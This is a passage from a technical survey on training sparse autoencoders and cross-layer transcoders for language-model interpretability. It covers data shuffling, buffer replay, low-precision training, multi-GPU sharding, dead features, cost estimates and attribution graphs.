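Without shuffling, a batch of 4,096 activations would cover only about four documents of 1,000 tokens each. The SAE would adjust its features to those four, then to the next four, partly undoing its earlier adjustments each time.

Shuffling is easy when the data fits in one machine's memory. Anthropic's first method for larger datasets split the work into K jobs. Each job read the entire dataset and wrote its 1/K share of the shuffled result. By the time of *Towards Monosemanticity*, the dataset had reached 100 TB (100 billion activations of one kilobyte each), and a shuffle took days.

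Anthropic replaced this method with one that works in several passes. Its example assumes jobs that can each hold 100 gigabytes (GB) in memory and write 100 files of 1 GB. For the 100 TB dataset, the procedure would run as follows:

1. In the first pass, 1,000 jobs each load a different 100 GB, shuffle it and write it out as 100 files. The first file from every job goes into group 1, the second into group 2, and so on. This produces 100 groups of 1 TB.
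2. The second pass treats each group as a separate dataset. Ten jobs per group load 100 GB each, shuffle it and write 100 files. Every group splits into 100 smaller ones, so there are now 10,000 groups of 10 GB.
3. Each small group fits in memory. In the third pass, one job per group loads it, shuffles it and writes the final version. The groups in sequence form the shuffled dataset.

Each pass makes the remaining shuffles 100 times smaller. With these settings, one pass can handle 100 GB, two can handle 10 TB, three can handle 1 PB and four can handle 100 PB. The jobs read the data once per pass, for a total of 300 TB in the example. The earlier method would have read 100,000 TB with the same 1,000 jobs.

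Every job contributes exactly the same amount to each group, so the order is not perfectly random. This is unlikely to matter, and a much rougher shuffle may be enough. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled activations only within buckets of about a million. For the 9-billion-parameter model, a bucket takes about 14 GB, so one machine can shuffle it in memory. If documents are 1,000 tokens long, each bucket still mixes about 1,000 of them.

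Lieberum and colleagues suspected that a perfect shuffle would not significantly improve results, but they didn't test this systematically. The technical paper *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the newer suite kept the same bucket method. A team without a distributed shuffle therefore has a reasonable precedent for using large buckets, but no controlled comparison to support the choice.

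### Replaying a smaller buffer

All these costs would fall if an SAE could train on fewer activations and see each one more often. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) tested this in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* by fixing the total number of training examples, N, and varying the number of unique activations in the buffer, U. An SAE with N = 1.28 billion and U = 40 million goes through its buffer 32 times.

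A small buffer may lack some features, and replaying it can't supply them. If a feature is active on a fraction p of tokens and the tokens are independent, a buffer of U tokens misses it with probability (1 − p)^U. A feature that appears once in 10 million tokens has about a 14% chance of being absent from a buffer of 20 million tokens, and about a 2% chance with 40 million. Tokens from the same document are not independent, so Koriagin and colleagues use this calculation only to motivate their experiment.

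They trained 96 SAEs on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B with ordinary web text, one for each combination of four dictionary widths, three values of N and eight buffer sizes. All had an average of 32 active features per token. The buffers ranged from N/128 to N, and a buffer of size N means no replay. They then measured explained variance on a million held-out tokens.

In each series, explained variance rose quickly as the buffer grew and then levelled off. The table shows the results for N = 1.28 billion. A buffer counts as sufficient if its explained variance is within half a percentage point of the best result for that width.

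| Dictionary width | Best explained variance | Smallest sufficient buffer tested | Storage saving | Saving with the next larger buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 65.3% | 20 million | 64 times | 32 times |
| 32,000 | 68.1% | 40 million | 32 times | 16 times |
| 64,000 | 70.3% | 80 million | 16 times | 8 times |
| 128,000 | 72.0% | 160 million | 8 times | 4 times |

Doubling the SAE's width doubles the buffer size it requires. Once the SAE has had enough training, adding more training examples affects the required size much less. For the three narrower dictionaries, the same buffer size was sufficient at 640 million examples and at 1.28 billion.

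At two bytes per number, the full 1.28 billion activations take 9.5 TiB, while a buffer of 20 million takes 153 GiB. A large server can hold the buffer in memory and shuffle it there before every pass, so the team doesn't need a distributed shuffle.

To predict the results of other combinations, Koriagin and colleagues convert replayed data into an equivalent amount of fresh data. They adapted the formula from earlier work on language models that train repeatedly on the same text. With R = N/U − 1 as the number of repeats after the first pass, the effective count is:

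N_eff = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

R* sets how quickly repetition loses its value. If R is much smaller than R*, a repeat is nearly as useful as fresh data. If R is much larger, N_eff approaches a ceiling of U × (1 + R*), and more passes add almost nothing. Explained variance then depends on the dictionary width D and the effective count:

EV = 0.760 − 0.328 × D^(−0.486) − 0.440 × N_eff^(−0.477)

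R* = 103.3 × D^(−0.526)

The fitted numbers match the measurements if D is in thousands and N_eff is in millions. For 32,000 features, R* is about 16.7, so a buffer of 40 million activations used 32 times (R = 31) counts as about 604 million fresh ones. For 128,000 features, R* drops to about 8, and the same buffer counts as only about 355 million. Compared with training on 1.28 billion fresh activations, the formula predicts that this reuse lowers explained variance by 0.6 percentage points for the narrower dictionary and 1.2 for the wider one.

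The typical error of the fit is 0.48 percentage points, almost as large as the half-point tolerance, so the formula is better for choosing a starting point than for finding the exact buffer size. In six of the 12 combinations of width and budget, it gave the same range as the measurements, and in the other six it gave a buffer one step larger.

Koriagin and colleagues summarise the storage saving as 8 to 64 times, but one of their tables gives only 4 to 8 times for 128,000 features at every budget. The figures differ because they tested buffer sizes at intervals and reported a range between the smallest buffer that met the tolerance and the next larger one, while their summary uses only the smaller buffer. That buffer was tested in a single training run, without error bars. The saving also depends on the tolerance. At 640 million examples, halving the tolerance doubles the buffer for 128,000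 features and reduces the saving from 8 to 4 times.

The levelling-off also appeared at two other layers of the model, in three Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, and with two other SAE designs. It held for mathematical text and Python code, although mathematical text needed 80 million activations, compared with 40 million for web text and code. A team that studies specialised documents should therefore run its own test.

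A buffer that is large enough for good reconstruction may not be the best one for interpretation. Automatic labelling scores for the dictionaries with 32,000 and 64,000 features came close to their best only at 160 million activations, although they improved little beyond the recommended buffer. Feature absorption, in which a specific feature suppresses a more general one, got worse with larger buffers in the same dictionaries.

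Replay reduces computing time by a smaller factor than it reduces storage, because the SAE still processes all N examples. Suppose computing an activation takes three times as long as training the SAE on it once. If training on one batch takes one unit of time, eight batches of fresh activations take 8 × (3 + 1) = 32 units, while one batch used eight times takes 3 + 8 × 1 = 11. Computing time falls by a factor of 2.9, compared with 8 for storage. Koriagin and colleagues did not measure running times.

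Replay's benefit is least certain for wide dictionaries. The experiment tested up to 128,000 features, but both Gemma Scope suites include SAEs with about a million, and the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million. If the buffer kept growing in proportion to width, a million features would need about 1.3 billion unique activations and 34 million would need about 42 billion. Lieberum and colleagues trained their million-feature SAEs on 16 billion tokens, so replay could still cut storage by a factor of about 12. At 34 million features, it would reduce storage only if the training run used well over 42 billion examples.

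## Training a sparse autoencoder with millions of features

SAE training runs the same few steps on each batch of shuffled activations. These steps are the same for 16,000 features as for 16 million, but the number of weights, the computation and the memory all grow in proportion to the number of features. At about a million features, an SAE for even a small language model no longer fits on a single GPU under standard settings.

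### One training step

1. The program loads a batch of activations, often 4,096 of them, and rescales them so that their average size is about 1.
2. The encoder gives every feature a raw score for each token, an activation function sets all but a few scores to zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from the rest.
3. Backpropagation calculates each weight's gradient, which is how much the loss would change if the weight changed slightly.
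4. An optimizer, usually Adam, adjusts the weights. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the squared gradient, and uses them to set the size of each adjustment.
5. The program rescales each feature's direction to length 1.

A simple implementation performs six large multiplications per step, each involving all M × d weights of the encoder or the decoder, where M is the dictionary width and d is the model width. If a multiplication and an addition count as two operations, a step takes 12 × M × d operations per token. For 1,048,576 features on Google's Gemma-2-2B, where d is 2,304, that is 29 billion operations per token and 119 trillion per batch.

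### TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU

The sparsity penalty in the original ReLU design makes useful features weaker than they should be. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, demonstrated this at OpenAI by keeping the set of active features fixed and recalculating the best strengths. In ReLU SAEs, the strengths tended to rise. Newer designs therefore choose the active features without penalizing their strength. With zᵢ as the raw score of feature i, the three main rules are:

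TopK: fᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ is among the k largest scores for that token, otherwise 0

BatchTopK: fᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ is among the B × k largest scores in a batch of B tokens, otherwise 0

JumpReLU: fᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ > θᵢ, otherwise 0

The table applies them to two tokens and four features, with k = 2 and JumpReLU thresholds of 4, 8, 4 and 4.

| Rule | Kept from scores 9, 7, 6, 1 | Kept from scores 5, 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
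| TopK | 9, 7 | 5, 3 |
| BatchTopK | 9, 7, 6 | 5 |
| JumpReLU | 9, 6 | 5 |

TopK and BatchTopK let an engineer set the number of active features directly, without a sparsity penalty. TopK uses exactly k features on every token, which Gao and colleagues consider probably suboptimal. BatchTopK fixes only the average number per token. Which features it keeps for one token depends on the other tokens in the batch, so the finished SAE instead uses a fixed cut-off estimated during training.

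JumpReLU learns a separate threshold θᵢ for each feature. Its loss adds λ times the number of active features to the squared error. A tiny change in a threshold usually leaves that number unchanged, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. The program substitutes an approximate gradient, based on the scores that fall in a narrow band around the threshold. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind replaced the simple penalty with one that pulls the number of active features, L0, towards a target T:

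penalty = λ × (2 / T) × (L0 − T)²

It also added a penalty on features that activate too often, which eliminated every feature active on more than 10% of tokens.

All three rules need every raw score, so the encoder multiplication takes the same amount of compute for each. JumpReLU adds only one comparison per score. TopK must find the k largest of M scores for each token, and BatchTopK must search the scores for the whole batch at once, 4.3 billion in the example above. Both must also compare candidates across GPUs if the features are on different GPUs.

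The evidence on quality doesn't settle the choice. Gao and colleagues found that TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU at the same sparsity and about as well as Gated SAEs, an earlier Google DeepMind design. Google DeepMind considers JumpReLU slightly better than the alternatives, but each lab was evaluating the design it had chosen for its own SAEs.

### Memory for a million features

The first Gemma Scope suite includes an SAE of exactly this size. Neuronpedia's *12-GEMMASCOPE-RES-1M* page lists 1,048,576 JumpReLU features for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The encoder and decoder together hold

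2 × 1,048,576 × 2,304 ≈ 4.83 billion weights,

nearly twice as many as the language model itself. Standard training with Adam stores four 32-bit numbers for each weight.

| Stored for each weight | Bytes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The weight | 4 | 19.3 GB |
| Its gradient | 4 | 19.3 GB |
| Adam's average gradient | 4 | 19.3 GB |
| Adam's average squared gradient | 4 | 19.3 GB |
| All four | 16 | 77.3 GB (72 GiB) |

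An 80 GB Nvidia H100 has about 79 GiB of usable memory. The four items would fit, but the raw scores for a batch of 4,096 tokens take another 16 GiB at 32 bits each.

### Low-precision training

Storing numbers in fewer bits reduces memory use, but this works better for some numbers than others. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, by a Goodfire researcher posting as chanind-goodfire, compared eleven combinations of precision on one layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-3B. Each SAE had 32,768 BatchTopK features and trained on 500 million tokens.

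The most sensitive test used the first token of each text, which the researcher had left out of training. Activations on these tokens are about 14 times the ordinary size in Gemma and 55 times in Qwen. The table shows the reconstruction error on these tokens in Gemma, relative to training entirely in 32 bits. "Optimizer state" in the table means Adam's two running averages.

| Weights and multiplications | Optimizer state | Relative error |
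|---|---|---|
| All 32-bit | 32-bit | 1.00 |
| 16-bit weights | 32-bit | 0.99 |
| 8-bit multiplications, three variants | 16-bit or wider | 0.98–1.05 |
| 16-bit weights | 16-bit | 1.22 |
| 16-bit weights | 8-bit integers, stochastic rounding | 2.10 |
| 16-bit weights | 8-bit integers | 23.5 |
| 16-bit weights | 4-bit integers | 24.4 |
| 8-bit multiplications | 8-bit integers | 30.9 |
| 16-bit weights | 8-bit floating point | 65.7 |

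Adam's averages change only slightly at each step. If the values that the storage format can represent are far apart, ordinary rounding can erase that change every time. Stochastic rounding preserves small changes on average by choosing the direction at random. For example, it rounds 10.3 up to 11 with a probability of 30% and down to 10 otherwise. It added 1.6% to the time per step and used no extra memory.

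JumpReLU thresholds are also sensitive to rounding. With an 8-bit optimizer state, the thresholds moved about one-thirteenth as far per step as with full precision, and the SAE ended up with 70 active features per token instead of 17. Storing only the thresholds' optimizer state in 32 bits largely fixed this, although the researcher tested the fix with only one random seed.

8-bit state did little harm on ordinary text. Across 113 classification tasks, it lowered the average AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) by 0.0027 for Gemma and 0.0015 for Qwen, less than the difference between repeated full-precision runs. Ignoring first tokens when using the SAE can often avoid the large errors, but special tokens later in a text caused similar errors in Gemma.

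At 262,144 features, using 16-bit weights and 8-bit state cut memory from 49.6 to 22.5 GiB and made each step 1.4 times as fast. Initially, all eleven recipes ran out of memory at the same width, because a few small 32-bit quantities made the program convert the entire table of scores to 32 bits.

A second technique recalculates the scores in blocks of 65,536 features instead of storing them all. At 524,288 features, this halved memory use and made each step 39% slower. With both techniques, chanind-goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,048,576 features on one H100, which also held Gemma-2-2B. The run used 56.5 GiB of memory and took 0.78 seconds per step.

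That run showed that a million features fit on one GPU, but it lasted only 200 steps, or about 800,000 tokens, and the researcher measured quality only up to 524,288 features. At the same speed, training on the 16 billion tokens that Lieberum and colleagues used for their million-feature SAEs would take 35 days.

### Splitting the work over several GPUs

With data parallelism, each GPU holds a complete copy of the SAE in memory and processes different activations. At every step, the GPUs have to combine their gradients for all the weights. In the million-feature example, these gradients take up 19.3 GB in 32-bit precision.

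Alternatively, each GPU can hold a share of the features. Every GPU receives the same activations, calculates the scores for its own features and produces a partial reconstruction, and the GPUs add these together to get the full one. Each GPU can then update its own weights, so the GPUs exchange partial reconstructions instead of weight gradients. For a batch of 4,096 tokens, one partial reconstruction takes 38 megabytes, about 1/500 of the size of the gradients.

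TopK needs one more exchange to find the k highest scores across all GPUs. Gao and colleagues limited this exchange by capping the candidates from each GPU at twice its fair share. They split their largest SAE 512 ways using both kinds of parallelism, and used batches of 131,072 tokens to spread the communication over more data. Google DeepMind also relied mainly on splitting the weights for the multi-layer dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2, with very little data parallelism.

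### Sparse kernels

A standard matrix multiplication processes all features, including those with a strength of zero. With 100 active features per token, the decoder in the example needs only 230,400 multiplications, but a standard implementation performs 2.4 billion.

Gao and colleagues wrote GPU kernels that read only the active features. A training step has six large multiplications, and five of them can skip the inactive features. These five are the decoder's reconstruction and the gradient calculations. The sixth is in the encoder, which still has to score every feature to find which are active, so the theoretical reduction in computation approaches a factor of six. They found that the encoder did account for much of the remaining computation, and they report that a simple implementation could be ten times slower than their full system at the largest sizes.

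### Dead features

A dead feature no longer activates on any training data. Researchers commonly count a feature as dead if it hasn't activated in 10 million tokens. With TopK, only active features receive gradients from the reconstruction error, so a feature that never reaches the top k can't improve, but it still takes up memory and encoder time.

Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features died without countermeasures. They also note that only 12 million features were alive in the 34-million-feature SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. There are three common remedies:

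- **Initialisation.** Training starts with each feature's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction. The feature therefore responds to the same pattern that it adds to the reconstruction. The two sets of weights can then diverge during training.
- **Auxiliary loss.** The program calculates the error e = x − x̂ that the active features leave behind. It then uses the highest-scoring dead features to produce an estimate ê of that error, and trains on ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖². This gives dead features a gradient towards patterns that the others miss. Gao and colleagues typically used α = 1/32 and about d/2 dead features, which added about 10% to the computation.
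- **Resampling.** At intervals, the program gives dead features new weights, often pointing them at activations that the SAE reconstructs badly. Gao and colleagues did this four times per run for the older designs in their comparisons.

With the first two remedies, only 7% of the features in OpenAI's 16-million-feature SAE were dead. That left nearly 15 million live features, more than in Anthropic's SAE, which was nominally twice as wide. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a suite of SAEs from Alibaba's Qwen team, used the same auxiliary loss, and almost all of its SAEs had a negligible number of dead features.

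### Massive activations

The very large activations on first tokens can also distort an SAE trained in full precision. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction, the first principal component (PC1), accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variation in the middle layers of the ten language models they studied.

The first principal component (PC1) can make an SAE's explained variance misleadingly high. Suppose PC1 accounts for 99% of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it perfectly. If the SAE explains 99.7% of the total variance, the missing 0.3% comes entirely from the other 1%, so the SAE misses 30% of the variance outside PC1. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1.

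PC1 also makes it harder to identify important features. A TopK SAE can reconstruct PC1 from one feature or from several whose other components cancel out, and different random seeds lead to different combinations. Removing one feature from such a combination breaks the cancellation and harms the model's predictions, so these features rank as highly important. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second SAE training run, compared with an average of about 27 for 50 features chosen at random.

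Delisle and Tan's remedy is to bypass PC1. With v as its unit direction and x as an activation after subtracting the mean, they train the SAE on

x − (v · x) v

and add the missing part back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of top-50 features that recurred in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Error outside PC1 fell by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% in every other model tested. For a finished SAE, simply excluding features that point partly along PC1 from the importance ranking had a similar effect on recurrence, without any retraining.

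These experiments used small SAEs, only four times as wide as the activations, trained on five million tokens. The remedy changed average classification accuracy by less than one percentage point. It matters most for researchers who rank features by importance or rely on explained variance.

This problem affects some published SAEs more than others. In Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained share outside PC1 is typically about twice the overall figure. In Qwen-Scope, it is almost 100 times the overall figure on unfiltered text, but the two are nearly equal once the largest 0.8% of activations are removed. The Qwen team filtered such activations out of its training data, so users of those SAEs should filter them too.

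### Scaling laws

Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 and fitted a formula for the lowest error at a given compute budget:

error = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

The error is the unexplained share of the variance, and C is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The formula gives an error of 0.31 at C = 10⁻⁷ and 0.24 at C = 10⁻⁵, so 100 times as much compute reduces the error by less than a quarter. Halving the part of the error above the 0.09 floor would take nearly 4,000 times as much compute.

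A second formula covers SAEs that train until they stop improving, with n features and k active per token:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

With 16,384 features, 32 of them active, the predicted error is 0.51. Using eight times as many features lowers it to 0.42. Keeping 16,384 features but allowing four times as many to be active lowers it to 0.43. The second term, which is 0.20 with 32 active features, doesn't depend on n, so adding features can't reduce it.

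Wider SAEs also need more training data before they stop improving. For GPT-4, the number of tokens grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the SAE's width. Doubling the width therefore took about 1.6 times as many tokens and twice the compute per token, or about 3.1 times the total compute. Gao and colleagues expect this relationship to break down eventually, because each feature would receive fewer training examples as width grows. They also found that larger language models need wider SAEs to reach the same error.

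These formulas predict reconstruction error, which is only a rough guide to usefulness. An SAE with more features can have lower error without its features being easier to interpret.

### Landmark runs and open suites

| Release | Language models | Features per SAE | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 million to 34 million | One |
| OpenAI, 2024 | GPT-4 | Up to 16 million | One |
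| Gemma Scope, 2024 | Gemma 2, 2B to 27B | 16,000 to 1 million | All in the 2B and 9B models, three in the 27B |
| Llama Scope, 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B | 32,000 and 128,000 | All |
| Gemma Scope 2, 2025 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | 16,000 to 1 million | All, with the widest SAEs at four layers per model |
| Qwen-Scope, 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | 32,000 to 128,000 | All |

OpenAI trained its largest SAE on 40 billion tokens but didn't have enough compute to continue until the SAE stopped improving. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of the compute.

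The narrowest SAEs in the first Gemma Scope were trained on 4 billion tokens and the widest on 16 billion. Google DeepMind (2024) estimated that the whole suite took about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B. For Gemma Scope 2, the company saved work on the chat models by fine-tuning the base models' SAEs on chat replies.

The open suites of 2025 and 2026 cover more models and layers than the 2024 runs on Claude and GPT-4, but their SAEs have far fewer features. Users may not need the widest SAEs. For the chat version of Gemma 3 4B, Google's *Gemma Scope 2 4B IT* model card generally recommends SAEs with 64,000 or 256,000 features, although million-feature SAEs are available.

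Qwen-Scope includes two mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many alternative feed-forward blocks but use only a few for each token. One has 30 billion parameters, but its activations are only 2,048 numbers wide, the same as in the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. An SAE with 32,000 features is therefore the same size for either model. Capturing activations from the larger model requires more computing resources, but training the SAE does not. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes two SAEs for DeepSeek R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters.

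### Cheaper designs

Once sparse kernels are in place, the encoder uses the most compute. A Switch SAE reduces this by dividing the features among several smaller SAEs and sending each activation to only one of them. With 1,048,576 features in 16 groups, the encoder computes scores for 65,536 features per token, which takes almost 16 times less arithmetic. The weights still take the same amount of memory. Different groups may also learn the same feature, which would leave the dictionary with fewer distinct features than its width.

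An Expander SAE instead saves memory by restricting each feature's direction to a few randomly chosen coordinates, fixing the rest at zero, and using the same weights for the encoder (Mendoza-Smith, 2026, *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*). On Qwen2.5-3B, using seven of the 2,048 coordinates per feature kept 84% of a standard SAE's score on a test of how well the language model predicts text from the reconstructions. The decoder had 293 times fewer learned values.

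That is a substantial loss of quality, and the main experiments used only 4,096 features and 200,000 training tokens on a 70-million-parameter model. Using more coordinates per feature improves the reconstruction but saves less memory. Neither design appears in the large open suites, which use TopK or JumpReLU with full-length directions.

### A budget for one SAE on Kimi K2 Thinking

Goodfire trained an SAE on the 3 billion activations it captured from Kimi K2 Thinking, but its post doesn't give the SAE's width or training cost. The budget below estimates the cost of training an SAE on one layer of the same model, at two possible widths.

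| Item | 262,144 features | 1,048,576 features | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE weights | 3.8 billion | 15 billion | 2 × M × d, with d = 7,168 |
| Memory for weights, gradients and Adam | 60 GB | 241 GB | 16 bytes per weight |
| Capturing 3 billion activations | 476 GPU-hours | 476 GPU-hours | Goodfire's reported speed |
| Training on each activation once | 94 GPU-hours | 376 GPU-hours | 12 × M × d operations per token; **assumes** 200 trillion operations per second per GPU |
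| Training on 16 billion examples | 501 GPU-hours | 2,004 GPU-hours | **Assumes** about five passes over the stored data |
| GPU cost of capture and the longer training | $1,950 | $4,960 | **Assumes** $2 per GPU-hour |
| Storing 33 TB for one month | $660 | $660 | **Assumes** $20 per terabyte |

The assumed speed is slightly below the 234 trillion operations per second implied by the precision study's 262,144-feature run on an H100. The budget assumes the same type of GPU, no sparse kernels and no time lost to communication. It also assumes that five passes over the same data are nearly as good as fresh data, which no one has tested at these widths. On eight GPUs, the wider SAE would need about 30 GB per GPU for its weights, gradients and optimizer state, and the longer training would take about ten days.

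Sparse kernels could reduce the training time several-fold, but ten trial runs, each on a tenth of the data, would double the SAE training bill. The budget also leaves out salaries, and a few weeks of an engineer's time would cost more than all the GPU-hours in the table.

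## Training cross-layer transcoders and computing attribution graphs

Suppose a model has an SAE at every layer, and the SAEs show an active "Dallas" feature in layer 4 and an active "Texas" feature in layer 16. They don't show whether the first feature helped cause the second. The feed-forward blocks in between contain thousands of neurons, and the effect of one input on a neuron depends on all its other inputs.

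For example, the Dallas feature might add 2 to the input of a neuron that is active only above zero. If the other inputs add up to −3, the neuron outputs zero with or without the feature. If they add up to 1, the feature raises the output from 1 to 3. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out that an SAE feature typically combines a very large number of neurons. Tracing its effects therefore either produces an unmanageably large circuit or fails to separate effects specific to one text from those that hold in general.

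### Transcoders

A transcoder gets around this problem by standing in for the feed-forward block. It is a sparse dictionary that takes the block's input h and predicts its output m:

fᵢ = JumpReLU(eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

m̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

These equations have the same form as an SAE's, but training minimizes the error in the block's output, ‖m − m̂‖², instead of the error in rebuilding the input. The only nonlinear step now lies inside the features themselves. A feature s adds its direction dₛ to the residual stream, and a later feature t takes a weighted sum of that stream. On the same token, the direct effect of s on t through the residual stream is

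fₛ × (dₛ · eₜ).

The dot product is the same for every text. If it is 0.4 and feature s has a strength of 5, then s adds 2 to the raw score of t.

When each layer has its own transcoder, the same concept often appears many times, because models tend to strengthen a concept over several layers and each transcoder learns its own copy. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", for which per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features.

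### Cross-layer transcoders

A feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. It has a separate direction for each. The prediction for layer ℓ adds up the contributions of all features up to that layer:

m̂(ℓ) = c(ℓ) + Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} Σᵢ fᵢ(k) dᵢ(k→ℓ)

All layers train together, with the loss

L = Σ_ℓ ‖m(ℓ) − m̂(ℓ)‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(β ‖Dᵢ‖ fᵢ).

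Dᵢ is the vector formed by joining all of feature i's directions end to end, and the second sum covers the features of every layer. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty roughly counts active features and does little to shrink strong ones. In the Copenhagen example, the CLT replaced the chain with features in layer 1.

The extra directions make a CLT very large. For Llama-3.2-1B (16 layers, width 2,048) with 65,536 features per layer, each set of encoder or decoder weights holds 65,536 × 2,048 ≈ 134 million numbers. The encoders need 16 sets, one per layer. Features in the first layer write to all 16 layers, those in the second layer write to 15, and so on, so the decoders need 16 + 15 + … + 1 = 136 sets.

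| | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder weights | 2.1 billion | 2.1 billion |
| Decoder weights | 2.1 billion | 18.3 billion |
| All weights | 4.3 billion | 20.4 billion |
| Memory for weights, gradients and Adam, at 16 bytes per weight | 69 GB | 326 GB |

The language model itself has only about 1 billion parameters. The decoder count also grows with the square of the number of layers, so doubling the layers nearly quadruples the decoder weights if the model width and the number of features per layer stay the same.

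### CLT-Forge's training run

Draye and colleagues trained a CLT of this size with their CLT-Forge library on one server with eight H100s. The 326 GB would not fit on one GPU, so each held an eighth of the features, or about 41 GB under the assumptions in the table. Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours (136 GPU-hours), at about 4,900 tokens per second.

Most of the arithmetic is in the decoder. CLT-Forge uses an ordinary dense multiplication early in training, when many features are active, and switches to a sparse lookup, as in OpenAI's SAE kernels, once few enough are active. The lookup becomes faster at a lower number of active features than the arithmetic alone suggests, because it has to fetch directions from memory for each token, while a dense multiplication can reuse each weight for many tokens. The two methods were equally fast at about 20 active features when the dictionary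 was eight times as wide as the activations, and at about 100 when it was 32 times as wide. The Llama CLT's dictionary is 32 times as wide, and its number of active features fell below 100 a third of the way through training.

A faster lookup may still be possible. In an August 2025 post, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode compared several implementations. The PyTorch function that CLT-Forge uses took 1.87 seconds for a forward pass, while kernels from OpenAI and Meta took 0.84 seconds.

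Training a cross-layer transcoder also requires more communication between GPUs than training a single-layer one. Each GPU produces partial predictions for all 16 layers, so the GPUs exchange 16 times as much data per token. Ameisen and colleagues, as well as Lindsey and colleagues, describe an alternative that splits the decoder by output coordinate instead of by feature. The GPUs then exchange only the indices and strengths of the active features.

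### Costs for larger models

Ameisen and colleagues estimate the compute needed to train cross-layer transcoders for two Gemma 2 models, assuming the GPUs reach 50% of their peak speed. The table compares these estimates with the compute for the CLT-Forge run, calculated at six operations per weight per token, without sparse decoding.

| Language model | Features | Training tokens | Operations | H100-hours |
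|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 million | 300 million | 3.7 × 10¹⁹ | 136 (measured) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 210 (estimated) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 3,844 (estimated) |

The Llama run took 136 GPU-hours but would have taken about 20 at 50% of peak speed. A team using open-source software would therefore probably pay several times the estimates. Even so, at $2 per GPU-hour, the estimate for the 9-billion-parameter model is only about $7,700, excluding the cost of capturing and storing activations from every layer.

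Anthropic's largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features and trained on about 16 billion tokens. Anthropic has not published Haiku's width or number of layers, so outsiders can't calculate the cost in the same way.

Per-layer transcoders take less compute to train than CLTs with the same number of features, but they need more features to perform as well. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with equal training compute, CLTs did better on some measures and about equally well on others. In the joint post's GPT-2 experiments, CLTs generally beat per-layer transcoders with a similar number of parameters, though not dramatically. A team with one GPU can train per-layer transcoders one at a time, which isn't possible with a CLT.

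### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how the active features on one prompt contributed to the model's next token. It has four types of node:

- the tokens of the prompt;
- each active feature at each token position;
- error nodes, which hold the part of a feed-forward block's output that the transcoder failed to predict at that position;
- the most likely next tokens.

Because the error nodes supply everything the transcoder missed, the rebuilt computation matches the original model's output exactly on that prompt.

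The edges measure direct effects. Attention is nonlinear, and so is the rescaling of activations before each block. The method therefore records the attention patterns and scaling factors on the prompt and keeps them fixed. With these frozen, everything between two features is linear, and the edge from feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = fₛ × Σ_ℓ dₛ(ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ) eₜ,

where ℓ runs from the source's layer to the last layer before the target. J(ℓ) is a matrix that describes how the frozen model carries a change from the source's position at layer ℓ to the target's position. Suppose feature s has a strength of 2 and writes to three layers before t, which contribute 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the sum. The edge is 2 × 1.0 = 2. Apart from constant terms, adding up all the edges into t gives its raw score.

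### Computing a graph with circuit-tracer

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, present an open-source library that computes these graphs as follows:

1. It runs the model on the prompt and records the active features, the errors, the attention patterns and the scaling factors.
2. It selects the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if a smaller number already covers 95% of the probability.
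3. For each selected token, it runs one backward pass through the frozen model. This gives the direct effect of every earlier node on that token, and fills one row of a matrix.
4. It does the same for the active features, starting from each feature's encoder weights.

The decoder weights stay on disk until the program needs them, so memory use is close to that of the language model alone. A GPU with 15 GB of memory is enough for Gemma-2-2B, and the library has worked with models of up to 14 billion parameters.

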